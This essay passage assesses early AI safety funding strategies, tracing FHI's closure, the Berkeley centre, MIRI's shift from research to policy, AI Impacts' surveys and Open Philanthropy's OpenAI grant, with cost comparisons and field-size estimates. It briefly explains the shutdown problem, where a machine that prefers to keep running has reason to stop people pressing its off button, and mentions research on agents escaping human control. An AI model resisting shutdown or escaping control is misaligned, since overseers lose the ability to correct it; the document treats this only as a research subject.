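### The policy centre and the team that left

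The joint Oxford–Cambridge policy centre, which received the largest award in FLI's 2015 round, is hard to trace as a separate organisation. It opened in 2016 as the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, and Sandberg describes it as one of several linked projects that brought FHI closer to AI engineers and policymakers.

The Oxford policy work that lasted was done under another name, the Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up in 2017. The program studied how governments and companies should manage AI, and it became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FLI's money may have helped indirectly, but we have no evidence that it paid for Dafoe's team.

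The governance team would have been easier to move than the rest of FHI even if Oxford had treated both well. It had a single subject, which donors and governments increasingly cared about, while the rest of FHI worked on topics ranging from biosecurity to the long-term future of intelligent life. So although the two groups shared a building, a faculty and many of the same friends, and the one that left survived, comparing them is not a clean test of whether leaving made the difference. The comparison does show that leaving was possible. The team managed it a year into the freeze, when it still had enough people to form an organisation.

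### The Cambridge centres

Cambridge had two centres with overlapping interests. One of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was founded in 2012 with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its executive director. Sandberg calls it FHI's sibling. Both studied threats to humanity's survival, but in different ways. FHI helped create CSER, an early example of one institution producing another, well before the large donors arrived.

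The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. FHI also took part, and Russell's $1.5 million from the trust supported work at Berkeley. Leverhulme was willing to commit money to Russell for ten years, whereas Open Philanthropy was comparing five-year budgets when it planned CHAI. If the rest of the award followed the same timetable, the founding money runs out in 2026. Ten years is long enough for a doctoral student to graduate, take a postdoctoral position and apply for a permanent job, which makes it easier to recruit people who worry about committing their career to a new subject.

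### What a university gives, and what it can withhold

CHAI and FHI both belonged to famous universities, but CHAI's researchers depended less on their centre for their positions. CHAI's professors had posts in ordinary departments, its students were working towards ordinary doctorates, and they published papers that computer scientists knew how to judge. If every safety donor had stopped giving, Russell would still have been a professor of computer science and most of his students could have finished their degrees. At FHI, most researchers depended on contracts that the institute paid for and the faculty had to approve. Short contracts made it easier for FHI to risk hiring unusual people, but they also allowed the faculty to close it without dismissing anyone.

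Once a department gives a researcher a permanent post, both the department and the centre lose most of their power to tell that researcher what to study. Griffiths didn't need CHAI's permission to move to Princeton, nor did Abbeel to spend part of the centre's first year at OpenAI, and CHAI still lists them both. By contrast, FHI's director could replace someone whose work had stopped being useful, at least while the faculty let him hire.

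The standing that a centre gains from its university is harder to measure than posts or degrees. FHI staff briefed the United Nations and presented to the British Parliament, and it surely helped that they came from Oxford. The staff must have thought Oxford's name was worth a good deal of inconvenience, or they would have left sooner. The name gave them less protection inside the university, where philosophers who knew the institute were not especially impressed.

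The host university's power over hiring affected FHI's research as well as its size. In the early years, outside academics sat on its appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work they understood. Sandberg writes that it later became almost impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged in another faculty, and that the preference for conventional academic careers kept out some people from under-represented groups. New staff also had to fit Oxford's pay scale. These rules protect universities from favouritism and from making promises they can't keep, but they removed much of the benefit of flexible funding for an institute meant to bring several disciplines together quickly.

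### An outside employer

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, is an attempt to combine a university setting with flexibility. It employs people who work at CHAI, including Russell's assistant.

Open Philanthropy supported the arrangement in July 2017 and January 2019, and later gave BERI another $705,000 over two years. That last grant included one year of support for machine learning researchers BERI had hired and two years of support for CHAI. Open Philanthropy sent its much larger grants for CHAI to Berkeley. Also funding BERI makes sense if some of the work needs people a university would be slow to hire.

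This might have solved some of FHI's problems. A nonprofit could have hired the software engineers for Kulveit's forecasts while the researchers stayed at Oxford. But it could not have awarded doctorates, appointed a professor or made the faculty renew a contract. An outside employer also depends on the university's goodwill, because its staff need desks, access and colleagues who are allowed to work with them. FHI spent its last years in a building with several friendly nonprofits, but its staff still had to follow university rules. As university employees, they were not allowed to use the building's nap room.

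### The people after the institute

FHI had already lost most of its staff when it closed in April 2024. Sandberg mentions in particular the junior researchers who left after 2020, when the institute could no longer offer them a future. Those years probably did more harm than the closure itself, because people spent time on administration and job applications that they could have spent on research.

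Many of FHI's researchers kept working on the same problems. Toby Ord took up AI governance at the university's Oxford Martin School. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler continued to write on AI strategy. Jan Leike, who had left long before, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Ough also traces AI Impacts to a project that Katja Grace began with Owain Evans and others at FHI. These are the best-known names, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many others stayed in the field.

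The field lost the institute itself and, with it, a way for newcomers to enter. The freeze had stopped the Research Scholars Programme from taking anyone new, and the institute's scattered former staff could not easily run a replacement. At the institute's farewell, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace that particular kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right. Sandberg was sad to see it go but found some comfort in knowing that it had not outlived its purpose.

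Some FHI researchers later became affiliated with CHAI, which survived. Evans is an affiliate there. Michael Cohen, who was at FHI during his doctorate at Oxford, became a postdoctoral researcher under Russell, studying how to design advanced AI agents that would have no reason to escape human control.

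## What became of the independent safety organisations?

FHI left much of its largest grant unspent because a philosophy faculty controlled its hiring. Staff at an independent organisation answer to no faculty, so they should be able to work on safety full time, move quickly and take up questions that a university department would not reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI Impacts and OpenAI had much of this freedom when donors funded them between 2015 and 2017. All three still exist, but MIRI has mostly given up the research its early donors paid for, and OpenAI is no longer the nonprofit laboratory whose board Open Philanthropy joined.

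### A market in mathematical beliefs

MIRI's main award from FLI's 2015 round was $250,000, for work led by its research fellow Benja Fallenstein. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016) describes the plan as building "toy models" of the problems that a very capable machine would pose, including the shutdown problem. A machine that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from pressing its off button, while one that prefers to shut down has a reason to press the button itself. The researchers wanted preferences that would make the machine shut down when the button was pressed, without making it care whether anyone pressed it, but they found only partial solutions.

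Their largest result, logical induction, came from a line of research led by Scott Garrabrant. It deals with uncertainty about facts that logic settles. Nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi, for example, but a sensible person would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10 percent. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

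Garrabrant's team treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true. The prices meet the team's standard if no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose contracts betting that distant digits of pi are 7 keep selling for 20 cents. Only about one in ten pays out, so a trader who keeps selling them makes an average of 10 cents on each, and the total profit grows without limit. A market that meets the standard must eventually correct this price. The team proved that a computer program can meet the standard, though theirs is far too slow to use.

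MIRI hoped that its work on logical induction would help to model a machine that knows its programmers are unsure what their own code implies. The work is very abstract, has no obvious product, and is likely to interest few machine learning researchers. It is a good example of the unfashionable research that independence may protect.

### A hundred hours of reading

Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of the institute's research. It asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student for outside reviews, and pairs of its technical advisers read each of four papers. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

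The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper on self-reference by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers also agreed strongly that MIRI's agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that possibility looks much more likely.

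MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not its research had made progress. The prediction suited MIRI, but if it was true, the reviewers could not have told good research from bad in the time they had. Paul Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, which gives the prediction some support.

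Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Another concern was that only one member of staff, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, partly to recognise MIRI's early work on describing the problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

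The outside reviewers never saw MIRI's work on logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. A year later, a leading machine learning researcher with an interest in safety read the work and praised it highly. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, although Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, because by then it had made other grants in the field.

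MIRI's yearly support from its largest donor rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million mainly because one expert liked one of its results. Relying on a single expert is not absurd, since journals often use only two or three referees. But a professor whose paper gets a bad review can send it to another journal, and many different people judge the professor's work over a career.

### Less to read and more money

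| Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI | Amount | Period | Share of MIRI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | About a quarter |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | About half, including other support |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Not stated |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | About 60%, including the rest of the 2019 money |

These grants total $14.6 million, about 58 times Fallenstein's FLI award and not far below the $17.7 million the Berkeley centre received. Open Philanthropy says that by 2019 a committee was setting the amount.

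In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, because ideas about how to build safe AI might also help someone build dangerous AI. It published almost nothing that year. The concern was reasonable, but the policy left outsiders with less and less research to judge, and small donors could no longer tell whether MIRI had made important discoveries.

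In April 2020, MIRI announced the last and largest of the grants and said it was in an unexpectedly good position to expand its research team (MIRI, 2020). Eight months later Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

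Soares deserves credit for saying so. A professor who loses faith in a project can quietly drop it and report on other work, and MIRI's leaders could have continued for some time without outsiders noticing. But these events also show how little a large donor could learn in advance, because the leaders' own judgment had become almost the only public test of the programme.

### From theorems to a bestseller

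MIRI had changed direction before. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such machines safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities interested in rationality and threats to humanity's survival. It turned to the mathematical programme in 2013 and added a more engineering-based one in 2017.

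After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about researchers solving alignment in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction than MIRI had expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

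A dissenting footnote to the announcement argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. It recommended technical work on safety standards, aimed at regulators and company leaders, instead of philosophical arguments for the public. One reader worried that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research.

MIRI is now mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. It has a communications team of about seven and a technical governance team that studies questions such as how to monitor AI chips and what an international agreement should contain (MIRI, 2025). It still supports "a small amount" of technical alignment research. In its middle projection for 2026, it would spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly into governance.

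In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI reports in a fundraising appeal that several members of Congress said the book had helped their thinking, but concedes that it is too early to judge the effect.

The shift also meant that MIRI was putting its effort into the activity that had worried its largest donor in 2016. The donor may have worried too much, or MIRI may have improved. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent deep learning researchers, endorsed the book, so it did not put off all mainstream scientists.

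Whether MIRI's change of mission destroyed capacity depends on what a donor wanted to build. A donor who gave in 2015 to support mathematicians would now find few of them there, but one who wanted full-time staff trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would find more of them than before, with more money. It would be odd to value sticking to the original plan for its own sake, since MIRI was founded 26 years ago to speed up AI.

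### Reserves and rich donors

MIRI's savings made the change possible. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed it to go six years without a fundraiser. It cut spending from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 while it looked for a new plan, and then grew again. A research group funded by a three-year project grant would probably have broken up. FHI also had savings during those years, but could not use them to hire anyone.

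Reserves have a drawback for donors, because an organisation with enough money for several years doesn't need to persuade anyone that its new plan is better than the old one. MIRI had to make that case when it asked the public for $6 million in December 2025. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of work on long-term risks, matched $1.6 million of it. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz $10 million.

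Moskovitz gave 61 percent of the $16.3 million MIRI raised in these months, and the 350 smaller donors gave 11 percent. He also co-founded Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. A decade after its first large grant, MIRI has a new mission but still relies heavily on his fortune. This has worked out well for the institute so far, but depending on a large funder is risky. In 2020, MIRI was counting on $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and received $300,000.

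### AI Impacts and its surveys

Donors gave AI Impacts very little, the opposite of OpenAI's problem. Its $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute paid for little more than a part-time researcher. The institute's summary of the project describes a simple question that hardly anyone was studying: when might AI be able to do almost everything people can, and how could that go well?

In 2016 Katja Grace, who co-founded the project, worked with several academics, including Owain Evans at FHI, to survey researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. About 350 answered, roughly a fifth of those contacted. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent.

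The forecasts of timing were less reliable. In aggregate, respondents expected an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but thought machines would need about 120 years to be able to do every job. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

The survey still gave people better evidence than anecdotes of what AI researchers believed. According to Katja Grace's own website, the resulting paper was one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Nearly 2,800 researchers answered the 2023 survey, which the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* describes as the largest of its kind up to then.

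An academic could have run the first survey, and academics helped with it. But university researchers have less reason to repeat it, because they get more credit for new ideas than for asking old questions again. This is a modest but convincing case for a small organisation with a lasting interest in one subject. AI Impacts was also cheap to fund. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 over two years in June 2018, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (2020) records another $50,000 in November 2020. Together, the two grants equalled about five or six days of spending under Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

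Both grants to AI Impacts went through MIRI, so the group was not fully independent legally. This arrangement spared a tiny group much of the administration that a separate charity would need. It also meant that MIRI, itself a small institution, helped to keep AI Impacts going, as it had done earlier with the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme.

AI Impacts tried to grow in March 2022, when Grace announced a "serious hiring round" in a post preserved on Longterm Wiki. She argued that better understanding of the situation was worth more at the margin than further technical or policy work. Grace still calls AI Impacts a "long-running project" on her website, but its current staffing is unclear. It has lasted for more than a decade without becoming large, and it is still closely tied to Grace in public.

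### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Seb Farquhar, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated that all the organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines spent about $6.6 million in 2016, less than one year of the grant. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board and helping to oversee its safety and governance work.

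Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from what the money bought. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy believed that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to matter far more than groups that studied risk without building advanced systems. It also hoped that a place inside a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and better paid as a career.

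Unlike MIRI, OpenAI worked mostly on making AI more capable, and only part of its staff worked on safety. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might increase the risks. Open Philanthropy believed that OpenAI's leaders had since moved closer to its own view.

Critics objected within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) questioned why a donor should have to pay so much for a say in how OpenAI was run. In the comments, he considered the suggestion that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and that no other organisation could use that much. He replied that this would contradict Open Philanthropy's published reasons, which rested on the partnership. The suggestion was at least half right about the field, since the Berkeley centre had asked for much less and MIRI's director wanted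 a budget of only $3 million to $4 million a year.

The board seat may not have been for sale in quite the way Hoffman thought. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later forum discussion, one participant remembered Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, as relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. On this account, Altman would have welcomed Karnofsky but was not offering a seat to close a deal, which makes it harder to see why the grant had to be so large.

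Personal ties made the decision hard for outsiders to trust. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both had also been advisers on the review of MIRI's research the year before. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties to OpenAI when it announced the grant. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect people's privacy.

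In so small a field, some friendships between funders and grantees were unavoidable, and they can give a funder knowledge it could not get otherwise. But the case for this grant depended on a judgment of OpenAI's leaders and their values. People who lived with OpenAI's researchers were badly placed to make that judgment impartially, even though they were well informed.

### What the seat could not secure

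Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but this is little evidence that Karnofsky changed anything there. Open Philanthropy had planned to review thoroughly, after three years, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. It does not appear to have published such a review. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. A participant in the forum discussion warned that it is generally hard to establish what difference one board member made.

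OpenAI produced useful safety research in these years. In 2017 its safety team worked with DeepMind's on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dewey thought the work very promising, though he said Open Philanthropy had played no direct part in it. The method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Training AI to do what people want can make it both safer and easier to sell, so even OpenAI's best safety work is hard to separate from its commercial success.

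OpenAI also changed its nonprofit structure in 2019, creating a profit-making arm to raise more money than donations could provide. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The full board could not enforce its decision, so a single donor's seat on it was never much of a safeguard.

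Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved another reorganisation of OpenAI in October 2025. They attached conditions on oversight and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. The foundation has since made grants, including $40.5 million for work such as civic engagement and job training, or about 0.03 percent of its $130 billion. The head of another foundation called the amount embarrassingly small.

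OpenAI does have safety researchers. At least two former Berkeley doctoral students have worked there, one of them on model safety. But a sensible count of safety capacity would include only the people who work mainly on safety, not the whole company, even though donors once funded it to make AI beneficial. Even that count would overstate OpenAI's contribution if, as some critics think likely, the company made the problem worse by speeding up the race to build powerful systems.

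### Where people went

Several researchers left these organisations and continued to work on AI safety elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser went from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, where he helped shape the field as a grantmaker. Andrew Critch, who wrote one of the papers from Fallenstein's grant, later worked at the Berkeley centre. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI during its engineering-based programme, moved to Anthropic to work on alignment. These cases may not be typical, since people who left the field are less visible, but they do show that MIRI's early researchers could find safety work elsewhere when its plans changed.

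The departures from OpenAI had larger effects. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Christiano left the same year to start a nonprofit alignment group, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. Jan Leike co-led the team OpenAI had set up to control superhuman AI. He criticised the company's priorities when he left for Anthropic in 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team.

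If OpenAI trained these people or gave them their first well-paid jobs in safety, some of what Open Philanthropy hoped to build has survived in other organisations. But many of them now work for Anthropic, which also builds and sells advanced AI, and a donor to the original nonprofit has no say in their work there.

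## Can the two strategies be compared on equal terms?

Jan Leike worked at FHI and OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, so donors to either FHI or OpenAI could count him among their results. A comparison of project grants with institutions has to decide who gets credit in many cases like his and adjust for very different sums of money. The Berkeley centre is the easiest institution to start with, because we know what Open Philanthropy paid and where many of the students went.

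### What the centre's money could have bought

The centre's first grant was $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.11 million a year. The Open Philanthropy Project reported an average budget of $60,000 a year for many of the 2015 projects, so a year's funding for the centre would have covered about 18 projects at once. Each project lasted three years and cost about $180,000 in total, so the whole grant would have paid for 31 projects, seven more than the number of established academics FLI funded.

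The two later grants brought the total to $17.7 million, enough for 98 projects. Some of the centre's achievements depended on this later money, so the comparison is worth making both with and without the later grants.

Eight of the centre's former doctoral students have safety jobs elsewhere. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the centre has the equivalent of 10 full-time safety researchers, while the centre's website lists 33 researchers and doctoral students. Adding the eight former students to the lower figure gives about 18 people still in the field. The table shows how much the projects would have to produce to be as good a use of money as the centre.

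| Measure | The centre's result | To match the first grant (31 projects) | To match all three grants (98 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still in the field | About 18 | More than one from every two projects | One from every five or six |
| Organisations still active | 1 | One from 31 | One from 98 |
| People trained who now work on safety elsewhere | 8 | One from every four | One from every twelve |

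The lower price makes the centre look too cheap, since later grants helped to pay for its present staff and students. The higher price makes it look slightly too expensive, because many of the students funded by those grants have not graduated yet.

On the first measure, the centre does better at either price. Of the 12 professors whose careers are easiest to follow, only Seth Herd moved to full-time alignment research, years after his grant. Even if FLI gets full credit for him, one in 12 is well below one in five or six. The other 12 professors might raise the average, but they would have to do much better than the more famous 12 to close the gap.

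The projects do surprisingly well when organisations are counted. Vincent Conitzer's laboratory appears in the 2025 analysis with eight researchers, and one laboratory from 24 grants is a better rate than one from 31. But the analysis dates his group to 2022, several years after the FLI money ran out, so somebody else paid for it. The count is also crude, because an organisation with one employee counts as much as one with 50.

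All these prices are too low because they leave out other funding. The Leverhulme Trust and other funders helped pay for the centre, and other money probably supported many of the students on the projects. Without full budgets for both sides, we can compare what the two donors got for their money, but not the full cost of each result.

### Who gets the credit for Russell?

Russell received money under both strategies. When Open Philanthropy planned its grant for the centre, it listed his roughly $340,000 from FLI among the funds he already had. Two of the centre's other founding professors also had FLI grants.

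Dylan Hadfield-Menell is the clearest example of this problem. He was the first author of the best-known paper from Russell's FLI project, and he is now on the centre's list of former students. If the centre gets the credit for him, it has trained eight people who work on safety elsewhere, and the professors' projects have no clear case from 24 grants. If the FLI grant gets the credit, the counts are seven and one.

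At the higher price, the projects then need one person from every 14 projects to match the centre. They still fall short, but counting Jacob Steinhardt, who worked with Percy Liang under another FLI grant, gives them one from every 12 and puts them ahead. Steinhardt is a doubtful addition because he was already committed to safety, but a measure whose result two people can reverse is not a good basis for choosing a strategy. At the lower price, the centre is well ahead however we count those two people.

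The cost per person depends on which funder gets credit for the centre. If Open Philanthropy does, the centre produced 18 people at almost $1 million each. A supporter of the 2015 round could argue that Russell's FLI grant made the centre possible, which would lower the cost to about $19,000 each ($342,727 for 18 people). That gives the grant far too much credit, because Russell was worried about advanced AI before he received the grant and did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money.

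Even so, both grants may have been necessary. Suppose the centre would have failed without the students and early results that FLI paid for, and would also have failed without Open Philanthropy's grant. Each donor could then truthfully say that the field would have 18 fewer people without its grant. Adding the two claims would give 36 people, twice the actual number. A donor deciding on a single grant can reasonably count everything that depends on it, but someone comparing the two strategies can't credit both with the same 18 people.

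### Committed people and renewed grants

Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for his existing commitment to safety, and some of his students probably chose him for the same reason. If half of the eight former students in safety jobs would have taken such jobs without the centre, it added only four people. To match the centre's first grant, the projects would need to add one person for every eight projects, or one for every 25 to match all three grants.

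The projects need the same correction, especially the eight in the effective altruism community that might have happened anyway. A proper test would have offered centres to some professors with no particular interest in safety and small grants to some who were as committed as Russell. Donors had good reasons not to do this, but without such a test we can't separate the effect of a centre from the effect of choosing Russell to run one.

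Choosing the Berkeley centre as the example introduces another bias. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £14.9 million in 2017 and 2018, and FHI has since closed. Comparing the most successful centre with an average project would be unfair, and the most successful project in the 2015 round was probably Russell's.

Renewals make survival hard to interpret too. Open Philanthropy more than doubled the centre's yearly support in 2021, whereas FLI's grantees had no second round to apply to until 2018. Nobody offered Tom Dietterich's laboratory $2.4 million a year. The centre therefore survived partly because its funder kept paying. The decision to renew is some evidence of quality, since the funder knew the centre well, but it isn't independent proof that centres last longer than projects.

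### Where safety researchers work now

The whole field is much larger than the groups these donors paid for. The 2025 analysis estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It doesn't give totals by type of employer, but adding up its entries for the technical groups that are still active gives roughly these numbers:

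| Employer | Technical safety staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 260 | 43% |
| Universities | 130 | 22% |
| Large AI developers | 90 | 15% |
| Smaller companies | 75 | 12% |
| Governments | 50 | 8% |

Universities still matter, but few of their safety groups began with funding for established academics. In the technical list, only Russell's centre and Conitzer's group have leaders who received 2015 grants as established academics.

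Younger people funded by the early donors did more. Former students of the Berkeley centre started or run three of the groups: FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and Hadfield-Menell's laboratory at MIT. Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, who won FLI research grants early in their careers, started two more, and Steinhardt, whose own FLI award paid for a summer programme, started another. Together with the groups of Russell and Conitzer, these have about 64 technical staff, or a tenth of the total. This is some evidence for backing people early in their careers, but Christiano, Evans and Steinhardt were already interested in safety in 2015 and might have founded their groups without FLI's money.

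Policy work is more closely connected to the early institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, has about 40 staff, and the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge has 25. Governments employ more people, with 50 at the European AI Office, 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute (including its technical staff) and 10 at its American counterpart, according to the same analysis.

These figures are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then on what its author calls an intuitive guess. It counts five people in advocacy at MIRI, although MIRI's communications team alone has about seven. Readers also thought the numbers for the large developers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the analysis.

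A newer count suggests that the gap is much bigger. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a total of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis found only 15 technical researchers and 10 people in governance.

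Growth between the two counts can't plausibly explain such a difference. Olson's total may include people who stop users from misusing products, whom the earlier analysis would leave out, and Mentat complains that the count doesn't define safety work. Using her figure of 373 in the table anyway raises the large developers' share of technical staff from 15 percent to about 42 percent. The companies' share therefore depends mainly on who counts as a safety researcher.

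### What researchers say drew them in

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds programmes that bring people into work on global catastrophes, surveyed people in the field in 2020 and again in 2023 about how they got there.

The first survey went to 242 invited people who were already doing or considering "longtermist" work, meant to improve the distant future, and 217 answered. AI was only one of their subjects. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018, which makes this the better survey for judging the early grants.

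Respondents first named whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, and later rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups from a list. Seven influences did well on every measure the team used. These included FHI, the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and local effective altruism groups. OpenAI did well on some measures and less well on others.

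This is good evidence that FHI brought people in, but we can't credit all of its influence to new money. FHI was ten years old in 2015, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written much of their best-known work by then. On one measure, direct contact with particular people received about 30 percent of the credit, compared with 40 percent for organisations, and a professor or a friend can provide that contact without a centre.

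The 2023 survey asked respondents for the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of the team, reports answers from 329 people:

- 25 percent named a university group, such as a student club for effective altruism.
- 20 percent named 80,000 Hours.
- 12 percent named an effective altruism conference.
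- 11 percent named Yudkowsky's writing.
- 4 percent named Bostrom's writing.
- 3 percent named FHI.

The published list includes influences that only five people named, but not the Berkeley centre or FLI's grants. Most respondents seem to have first become involved through books, friends and student clubs, and only later through a research organisation. Student clubs are cheap compared with either of the early strategies, so donors in 2015 may have been choosing between two options that were both less effective at recruitment than student clubs.

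But the samples would make it hard for the first strategy to do well. The funder found respondents through its own contacts and, in 2023, partly through capacity-building organisations. A student who became interested in reliable AI in Dietterich's laboratory and never met an effective altruist would probably not have been invited. Rose also points out that the 2020 survey was mainly about success stories. People who were put off by a student club, or who left the field after a bad year at an institute, were unlikely to be included.

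The funder's role might also have changed the answers. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding, and the essay warns that they may have had the funder's grantees in mind because they knew who was asking. One sign of this is that in the 2020 results, Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when its name was on the list, but 13th or 15th when people answered without a list. Some respondents also worked for organisations that depended on its grants, and the funder could see who gave which answer.

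The essay includes several career stories, chosen to illustrate its argument. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job at a trading firm in 2020 but instead spent a year on internships at FHI, DeepMind and the Berkeley centre. He says the FHI work had no impact and calls the Berkeley internship, which he did remotely, "a bit of a mess", but the year convinced him that safety was a realistic career. A count of papers would have missed this main benefit of his internships. If people were counted instead, each of the three employers could claim him, as could 80,000 Hours, a student group and a summer camp.

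### Would the field have grown anyway?

Most of today's safety organisations did not exist when the early grants ran out. In the 2025 analysis, groups founded before 2020 have 19 percent of the active technical staff, those founded from 2020 to 2022 have 41 percent, and those founded from 2023 onwards have 40 percent. Companies were hiring quickly in these years, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the risks of AI much easier to take seriously. These changes might have produced a field of similar size whatever donors had done in 2015.

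The growth rate fits rather well with the explanation that safety research simply grew along with the rest of AI. One reader of the analysis used company payrolls and the number of machine learning papers to estimate that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If the technical safety field had 30 people in 2015 and grew by 35 percent a year, it would have had about 600 in 2025, almost exactly the analysis's total.

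The analysis overstates the size of the early field, so its figure of 21 percent for safety's annual growth is too low. Because of that figure, the reader had instead concluded that safety was growing more slowly. However, the close match is partly luck, because the figure of 30 people is a recollection and much of the evidence about company payrolls comes from after 2021.

The dates also count against the simplest version of the industry explanation. About three-fifths of the technical staff in 2025 worked at organisations that had opened by the end of 2022, and nearly all of these organisations opened before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Many did most of their hiring later, but their founders had already decided to start them. OpenAI's earlier language models may have persuaded some founders. Others had trained at the Berkeley centre or worked for organisations the early donors supported.

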